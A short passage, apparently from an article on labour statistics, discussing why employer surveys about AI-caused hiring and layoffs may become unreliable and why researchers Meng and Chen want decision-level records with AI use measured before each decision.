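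Asking employers how many people they hired or laid off because of AI would be quicker, and Goldschlag supports trying it in the monthly survey of job openings. But the answers would probably become less reliable over time. A firm that adopted AI in 2024, replaced its software in 2025 and reorganized its departments in 2026 may not know which of these changes led it to cut a job.

Meng and Chen therefore ask for records of whether an employer advertised a position, replaced someone who left, renewed a contract or dismissed a worker. They want AI use measured before each decision. Otherwise a company that froze hiring because of high interest rates and then bought AI to cope with the staff shortage would look like one that stopped hiring because it had AI.
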